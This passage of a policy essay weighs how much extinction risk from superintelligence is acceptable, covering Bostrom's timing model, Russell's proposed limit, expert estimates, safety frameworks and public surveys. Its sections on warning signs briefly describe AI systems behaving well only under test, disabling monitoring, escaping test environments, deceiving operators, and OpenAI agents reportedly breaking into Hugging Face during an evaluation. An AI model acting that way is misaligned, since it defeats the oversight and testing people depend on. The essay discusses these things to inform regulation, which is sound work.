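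Bostrom also considers what happens when nobody knows how dangerous the system is. In his model, researchers test it periodically, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with an 80% risk usually fails, but a pass does little to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best plan is to launch sooner after passes and later after failures, instead of fixing a date in advance. In one scenario, testing lengthened the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowered the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, it shortened the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raised the risk. But testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to delay when the system fails.

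A real pause might also achieve less than the model assumes. Bostrom warns that it could push development towards less careful countries or the military, or become permanent. It might also give computers and algorithms time to improve so much that AI advances dangerously fast when the pause ends. One reader objected that many of these examples describe failed pauses, not successful ones. That is true, but governments have to choose among the pauses they can enforce. If a pause would not produce safety progress, people would die during the delay without the launch becoming safer.

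### Objections to counting only existing people

#### Later generations

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that the analysis leaves out future generations, although many people alive today care about them. Another objection, from the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to risk everything for a small chance of immortality. Suppose a medieval king believed that an alchemist's elixir had a 5% chance of letting everyone live for 1,400 years and a 95% chance of killing everyone. The now-or-never calculation would favour trying it, and if he had, probably nobody would be alive today.

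Bostrom replied that he doesn't think the interests of existing people are the only correct standard, but that they could be part of a more plausible view, so it is worth working out what they imply. He also argued that governments generally give little weight to people who might be born in future millennia. A critic answered that giving future people less weight is very different from not minding human extinction as long as everyone now alive has a happy life.

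This is a serious problem for the results, because even a modest concern for later generations can change them a lot. One reader recalculated a case in which the risk starts at 20% and falls each year to 90% of its previous level. Launching after eight months is best for existing people and gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they gave up a tenth of that for the sake of later generations, they could wait 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%.

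In the worked example with a 10% risk, waiting is better than launching at once if the survival of later generations is worth more than about four times the long lives of everyone now alive. In Bostrom's own scenario of 10¹⁶ future lives, their value is more than 20,000 times that threshold. Someone could therefore give each future year of life a thousandth of the weight of a present one and still prefer to wait.

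#### Children and parents

People who care nothing for distant generations may still care about their children and grandchildren. An elderly person might gain from an early launch but prefer to wait for the sake of a grandchild, who has decades to live anyway. Bostrom accepts this but points out that the young also love their parents and grandparents, who may not survive a delay. He thinks the two effects may roughly cancel out.

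A person's concerns for different living relatives may offset each other, but nothing offsets concern for grandchildren not yet born. Many parents would also think it worse to expose a child to a new risk of death than to fail to save an elderly relative from an existing one, a distinction that averaging life expectancies leaves out.

#### Consent

The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent. A heart patient chooses whether to have the operation, and if it fails, only the patient dies. Whoever launched superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including people who had refused it. Haggstrom considers a requirement of unanimous consent too demanding, since it would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

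Haggstrom doubts that the public would give permission to take such a risk. He expects the average person to reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. This is a guess, but it fits with how little interest many people show in living for centuries. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that calculating the consequences can inform a decision, whoever makes it. That is a reason to do the calculation, but it doesn't give anyone permission to act on the result.

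#### Other routes to longer life

How much people lose by waiting depends on how long they would live without superintelligence. In the worked example, if ordinary medicine raised remaining life expectancy from 40 to 80 years, the highest risk at which launching at once is better than waiting would fall from 32% to 18%. At a risk of 10%, waiting would become the better choice once people could expect to live about 155 more years.

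Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing could justify a much longer delay, even before it had saved anyone. If people became confident that medicine would slow ageing by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years might expose them to no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does now.

One reader complained that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* models the pace of AI safety in great detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom replied that longevity medicine has progressed slowly so far, but that less advanced AI might speed it up. Other readers suggested cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Its chance of success is unknown, but a failure would harm only people who had chosen it and were already dead. Bostrom thinks existing methods may preserve people well enough, but notes that very few sign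 up.

#### Unequal gains

Old and young people have conflicting interests that are not visible when the calculation uses an average life expectancy of 40 years. In the worked example, someone with ten years left should want an immediate launch if the risk is below 66%, while a child with 70 years left should want one only if the risk is below 21%. At a 40% risk, the older person would want to launch immediately, but the child would do better to wait about 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would also favour an earlier launch, because people who are poor or ill have less to lose.

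Bostrom rejects the view that the young should have priority because a person who has reached 70 has already had a full life. That view would make the best launch date much later. He argues that a long old age seems unattractive mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health, so most still valued their time highly.

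The calculation also assumes that everyone would receive the treatment. If only 1% of people did, the now-or-never break-even would fall from 97% to 25%, even if we count total years of life. If only 3,000 billionaires received it, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. Everyone else would bear the same risk of death without gaining any years, so if they considered only their life expectancy, they should refuse any risk.

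## AI: estimated risks, proposed limits and who decides

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, has suggested that people would regard an extinction risk from AI "closer to 1 in 100 million per year" as reasonable. He was giving pre-trial testimony in December 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. Russell said the risk should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers. Nothing the heads of AI companies had said gave him reason to think the real risk was anywhere near that low.

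NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that the judge ruled in April 2026 that Russell could not discuss extinction or catastrophe at the trial, so the jury would not hear this argument.

The limit matches Kent's figure for the yearly chance of a 10-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025) recounts an interview in which Russell also reached the limit by comparing extinction with a nuclear meltdown. Russell argued that if people accept a 1 in 10 million chance of a meltdown each year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion.

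Russell's nuclear comparison is questionable in both its starting point and its scaling. American regulators have long used a benchmark of about 1 in 10,000 a year for serious damage to a reactor's core, which is 1,000 times more lenient than his starting point. But his scaling is too lenient, because extinction is far more than 10 or 100 times worse than a meltdown. If a meltdown killed 1,000 people, extinction would kill eight million times as many. Scaling the American benchmark in proportion to deaths gives a yearly limit of 1 in 80 billion, about 800 times stricter than Russell's 1 in 100 million. His figure is therefore best read as a rough upper limit, and it still allows about 80 expected deaths a year.

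### The September 2026 dispute

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

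Spread evenly, a 10% risk over ten years is

1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.05% a year

which is about a million times Russell's limit. At that limit, humanity would take about 10.5 million years to run the risk that Hubinger expects in ten.

The risk is probably not spread evenly over the decade. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that Hubinger considered the current risk low, so most of it must come later, from more capable systems. Maxwell also describes the 10% as the risk without proper safeguards, a condition that does not appear in the sentence Shendruk quotes. This condition affects how a limit would apply, because a 10% risk without safeguards is a reason to add them, but if the risk is still 10% with the safeguards people expect to have, that is a reason not to go ahead.

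Other estimates also far exceed Russell's limit. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, once said he would advise governments to assume a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. The quotation appears in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an essay from a research institute that expects superintelligence to cause extinction. Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026 users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the risk of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, and AI accounted for about three percentage points of that. Shendruk cites a 2022 exercise in which 169 forecasters and experts estimated the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. Specialists in existential risk gave the highest median of any group, 4.75%.

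| Estimate | Average yearly risk | Multiple of 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: over 10% in 10 years | over 1 in 95 | over 1 million |
| Hinton: 10% in 20 years | 1 in 190 | 525,000 |
| Existential-risk specialists: 4.75% by 2100 | 1 in 1,600 | 62,000 |
| Metaculus users, AI only: 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,450 | 41,000 |

### Objections to the estimates

#### No record of comparable events

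*Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) contrasts these figures with forecasts made during the Covid-19 pandemic. Epidemiologists could study infected populations, compare earlier outbreaks and rely on well-tested biology. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a probability can come from the frequency of similar past events or from a tested theory. Neither exists for extinction by AI, so estimates rest on personal judgement. Good forecasters have shown skill on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, but that is little evidence that they can estimate the chance of rare disasters. If someone gives a 5% chance to events that really have a 0.05% chance, the error will be hard to detect, because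 the events would rarely happen at either rate.

Averaging many guesses doesn't solve this. If everyone lacks the same evidence, their errors may all lie in the same direction.

#### Vague outcomes

People who give a figure for "doom" may mean extinction, permanent loss of human control or something milder. Axios reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Whitworth describes that figure as Amodei's probability of catastrophic harm, and Russell compared his limit for extinction risk with figures of this kind. If only one in ten such catastrophes killed everyone, a 25% chance of catastrophe would mean a 2.5% chance of extinction. That is still far above Russell's limit, but comparing the limit with 25% would overstate the gap tenfold.

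In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) asks what could be similarly bad to extinction and objects that "AI" is too imprecise a name for a hazard. Risk analysis normally multiplies the chance of a hazard by what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is, so the analyst must specify the hazard. The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven made a similar complaint about a large survey of AI researchers published in 2024. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said he regretted taking part because the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism.

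The survey's results support him. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes one of its questions, about how likely AI was to cause human extinction or an equally severe and lasting loss of human power. The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Another group of researchers, asked about the same outcome but only if it came from people's inability to control advanced AI, gave a median of 10%. A narrower event cannot be more probable than a broader one that includes it, so at least some of these answers reflect the wording.

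#### False authority

Gold thinks that when the public hears "10%" from Hubinger, a company's head of alignment science, they assume it is an expert measurement. Gold also notes that Hubinger left college only in 2019, but this is a weak objection because more experience would not supply the missing data. A more serious concern is that people may trust a precise figure because it comes from an expert in building AI, which is a different skill from forecasting AI's effects on the world.

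Some readers also saw the warning as marketing, because Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public. A company may gain from making its product sound powerful, but it may also lose if alarmed governments restrict that product, so its commercial interest does not show which way the estimate is biased.

Axios notes that inside AI companies a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Outsiders hear the same number as a safety warning, like one from an aircraft manufacturer. Both readings can be right, because an uncertain risk can be high on average even if its most likely value is low. The example of the panel of experts showed this, and expected deaths depend on the average.

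#### Wide disagreement

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates from below 0.01%, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) estimates about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. Hinton said in April 2024 that he thought the risk was more than 50%, although he would give governments a figure of 10%.

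Experts seem to disagree partly because they have read different things. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least worried. These experts may be overlooking important arguments. But people who already worry about extinction are more likely to study AI safety, so the pattern does not show who is right.

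Kestin and Soares tested how easily estimates change by surveying people before and after a Harvard event where Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued that superintelligence would be lethal. The 89 people who answered both times chose among seven probability ranges. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% after about an hour of talk, discussion and questions. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and the other eight did not change theirs.

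The audience had chosen to attend, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. It is also reasonable to change one's mind after hearing an argument. But an hour's discussion would not change an informed estimate of the risk of flying by this much, and regulators could hardly enforce a limit on a risk if estimates of it can change this much in an hour.

#### What the objections establish

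Together, these objections are strong reasons not to treat any of the figures as a measurement, but they do not show that the risk is low. Gold agrees that AI poses serious risks and wants people to explain the dangers without inventing a probability. That works for a warning. However, someone deciding whether a system may be built is still, in effect, judging whether the risk is low enough.

How much the uncertainty matters depends on the limit. If LeCun's 0.01% referred to a century, it would allow a risk of up to 1 in a million a year, still 100 times Russell's limit. To go ahead under Russell's limit, someone would need to be far more confident of safety than LeCun's bound implies. But a planner who counts only people now alive and expects AI to save a million lives would have a limit of 1 in 8,000. That planner would go ahead at 0.01% and stop at 10%, so the decision would depend on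 whose estimate was right.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote about extinction risk from AI in October 2026, after joining the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he called himself "far too uncertain" to persuade anyone of a particular position. He had previously doubted that AI could want to kill people, since it would first need to have wants. He came to see his earlier arguments as the kind that occur to people first and already have well-known replies.

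Gowers nevertheless thought the work worthwhile. He wrote that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. The reduction he describes is 0.1 percentage points, such as from 10% to 9.9%. A relative cut of 0.1% in a 10% risk would save about 800,000. The calculation doesn't require knowing the total risk, but it assumes how much the work would reduce that risk, which nobody can measure either.

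### Limits without a measured probability

One way to regulate AI without a reliable probability of extinction is to make developers prove that their systems are safe. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, told the US Senate that governments already regulate nuclear power, aviation and medicines this way. He conceded that "safe" was too vague a requirement and proposed that developers first prove a system would not cross certain "red lines". These included copying itself, breaking into other computers, revealing classified information and defaming real people. Any system that crossed one would have to come off the market immediately.

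If the burden of proof is on developers, they must stop when nobody knows the risk, whereas without it they could continue. But it is hard to decide what counts as proof. A drug company can test a medicine on a few thousand volunteers before selling it to millions, but no small trial can show whether a superintelligent system would kill everyone. Russell compares such a system to an aircraft carrying the whole world that takes off, never lands and has never had a test flight. If developers had to prove that the risk was below 1 in 100 million, the chance of a flaw in the proof would exceed that limit, as it did for colliders, and the rule would amount to a ban until people understood these systems much better.

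Red lines are easier to enforce, though some can be oddly strict. Few developers, for example, could prove that a chatbot will never defame anyone. Russell also described the red lines as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

#### Limits on what a system can do

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish risk thresholds, which set how much risk is too much, from capability thresholds, which set what an AI system must not be able to do without further safeguards. Risk thresholds are more principled because they address the harm directly, but capability thresholds are easier to check, since testers can see, for example, whether a system can plan a cyberattack. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

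Suppose a regulator accepts an extinction risk of 1 in 100 million a year, and thinks that a system able to copy itself and resist shutdown would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction. The yearly chance of releasing such a system must then stay below

(1/100,000,000) ÷ (1/1,000) = 1 in 100,000

This is like the limit for Martian soil, which controls the release of a particle instead of its unknown consequences. But the 1 in 1,000 is still a guess. If the true figure were 1 in 10, the limit on releases would have to be 100 times stricter.

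Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000 for an AI system takes about 230,000 independent tests without a failure, by the rule of thumb used earlier for past survival. The tests help only if they resemble real use, and a system that recognises a test might behave well only during tests.

#### Limits on warning signs

Regulators could also require a halt after observed incidents, such as a system disabling monitoring, escaping from a test environment or deceiving its operators more often than a set limit. People can verify these incidents without agreeing on the probability of extinction.

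In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in which they were supposed to be isolated. Gowers says he found the incident more disturbing when he learned the details. Under Russell's 2023 proposal, breaking into another organisation's computers would have been enough reason to withdraw the system, whatever anyone thought the risk of extinction was.

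A warning-sign rule protects people only if dangerous systems show warning signs early enough. It works best for dangers that grow through visible stages. It would do little against a system that behaved well until it could no longer be stopped, so it complements limits on capability but cannot replace them.

### What the rules require

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable unless reduced. They also promised not to develop or deploy a system if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company was to choose its own thresholds, and the commitments specified no probability of extinction.

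The European Union's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI law, is more detailed. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), it requires companies to set "clear and measurable thresholds" for each serious risk they identify, and to explain how the thresholds guide their decisions. Under the code, companies should define levels of risk mainly by what a model can do, but may also add estimates of risk. The code lists loss of control among the dangers to consider, but lets each company decide what probability is acceptable.

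Companies' own frameworks follow the same pattern. *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, explains that thresholds mark the point at which a model needs closer inspection or stronger safeguards. Crossing one therefore does not necessarily mean stopping.

The Future of Life Institute lists 2025 frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. None of the five sets a maximum probability of human extinction. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but sets no maximum probability for it. The numbers in xAI's framework concern behaviour in tests. For example, xAI's criterion for releasing a model was that it answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the dangerous requests it was supposed to refuse.

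There are reasons to leave a probability out of a limit on AI risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of discussions around the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, warns against copying the precise limits used for aircraft and nuclear plants. Engineers in those industries know how parts fail and can combine the failure rates, but AI developers cannot yet do the same for a model. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) also found it unclear which thresholds would be appropriate.

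A safety framework without a risk limit still permits some level of risk, but the company hasn't stated what that level is. A developer that believes its technology has a 10% chance of killing everyone could comply with every capability threshold and continue building it. Stating a limit, even if nobody can measure the risk precisely, would at least force the company to explain why it is continuing despite its own estimate.

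General risk management sets only a very high upper limit on acceptable risk. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 dangers from AI for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). According to IDM's article about the study, *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, many frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". That is about 2% a year, which leaves open whether a lower risk, such as 0.1% a year, would be acceptable.

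### What the public would accept

Most polls ask people how likely extinction is or how much attention it deserves, not how much risk they would accept. One question in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), for instance, asked people to use a slider that started at zero to estimate how likely AI was to cause human extinction within the next ten or twenty years. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Someone could agree with that and still think a 1% risk is worth taking.

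An Australian survey comes closer to asking what is acceptable. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports the answers of 933 people, who considered catastrophic risk, a broader category than extinction:

- 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight.
- Half would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.
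- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay.

The first two answers imply very different limits. For someone who takes one flight a year, the aviation standard means a yearly risk of about 1 in 30 million, only three times Russell's limit. But half of the sample did not rule out a 1% risk when the benefits were large, and 1% is 300,000 times the aviation figure. As Fischhoff argued, people accept options, which combine risks and benefits, so the same person can sensibly want AI to be as safe as an aircraft and also accept some risk for a great benefit.

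The results also partly support Haggstrom's guess that most people would refuse a 1% chance of dying in return for a far longer life. The Australians split evenly, though they were considering only 20 extra years. Their support for a ten-year delay is more striking, because cutting the risk from 5% to 0.5% would save about 360 million lives in expectation if the catastrophe killed everyone, while about 620 million people would die of ordinary causes during the wait. In Bostrom's calculations for people now alive, those deaths can justify launching early. Most of the Australians either doubted that AI would prevent those deaths or thought it worse to cause deaths than to fail to prevent them.

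One survey in one country cannot establish a limit for humanity. People's answers also depend on the period and the benefits mentioned, as the flood experiments showed. Still, the Australian survey gives little reason to think the public would accept the risks AI researchers describe, since half of the respondents refused a 1% risk and Hubinger's estimate is more than ten times that.

### Who may set the limit

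Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reports Russell's charge that technology companies are gambling with humanity's future. Unlike players of Russian roulette, who choose to risk their own lives, the few thousand people building AI expose eight billion people to the risk. In Whitworth's interview, Russell asked by what right people who want to speed up AI risk everyone's extinction "without asking us".

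Company leaders may reply that stopping alone would achieve nothing. Russell told Whitworth that one chief executive felt trapped in an arms race that only governments could end, and expected them to act only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. That may excuse a company for not stopping alone, but it does not mean the public has consented to the risk. It also strengthens the case for an outside limit, since the competitors do not think they can set one themselves.

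Companies also have little public trust. Only 23% of the Australians surveyed trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, and 74% worried more about too little government regulation than about too much.

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds. Regulators answer to elected governments and, unlike companies, do not profit directly from a loose limit. But each regulator represents only one country. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote to take the risk would leave out about 96% of the people exposed to it.

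Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued more broadly for democratic judgement in their 2021 paper *Democratising Risk*. They said that research on existential risk had relied too heavily on the views of a small, unrepresentative group, many of whom valued technological progress and very large future populations. Those values affect which dangers researchers study and which risks they consider worth taking. Because all of humanity has a stake in those choices, Cremer and Kemp thought it undemocratic to base them on values that most people may not share. They also expected a wider range of people to notice errors that a like-minded group would miss.

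The preceding calculations support the first part of this argument. Changing the weight given to future lives, the discount rate or the aversion to risk moved the acceptable probability from 1 in 3 to far below one in a trillion. Expertise in physics or computing cannot settle which of those values is right.

Democratic judgement has its own problems. Voters can misread yearly risks, and one persuasive speaker swayed many newcomers at Harvard. A majority may also impose a risk on a minority that refuses it, and children and future generations have no vote. Requiring everyone's consent would protect that minority, but, as Haggstrom noted, it would amount to a ban, even on a technology that would make everybody safer.

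Some of these problems are reasons to improve the procedure. A randomly selected assembly of citizens could spend weeks on the question, hearing from opposing experts and seeing each risk stated both per year and over a century. Experts would estimate what might happen, and the assembly would recommend how much risk the benefits could justify. Several countries could hold such assemblies before negotiating a common limit. Kent's advice to agree on the limit before anyone proposes the experiment would be useful here too, although AI is already being developed.
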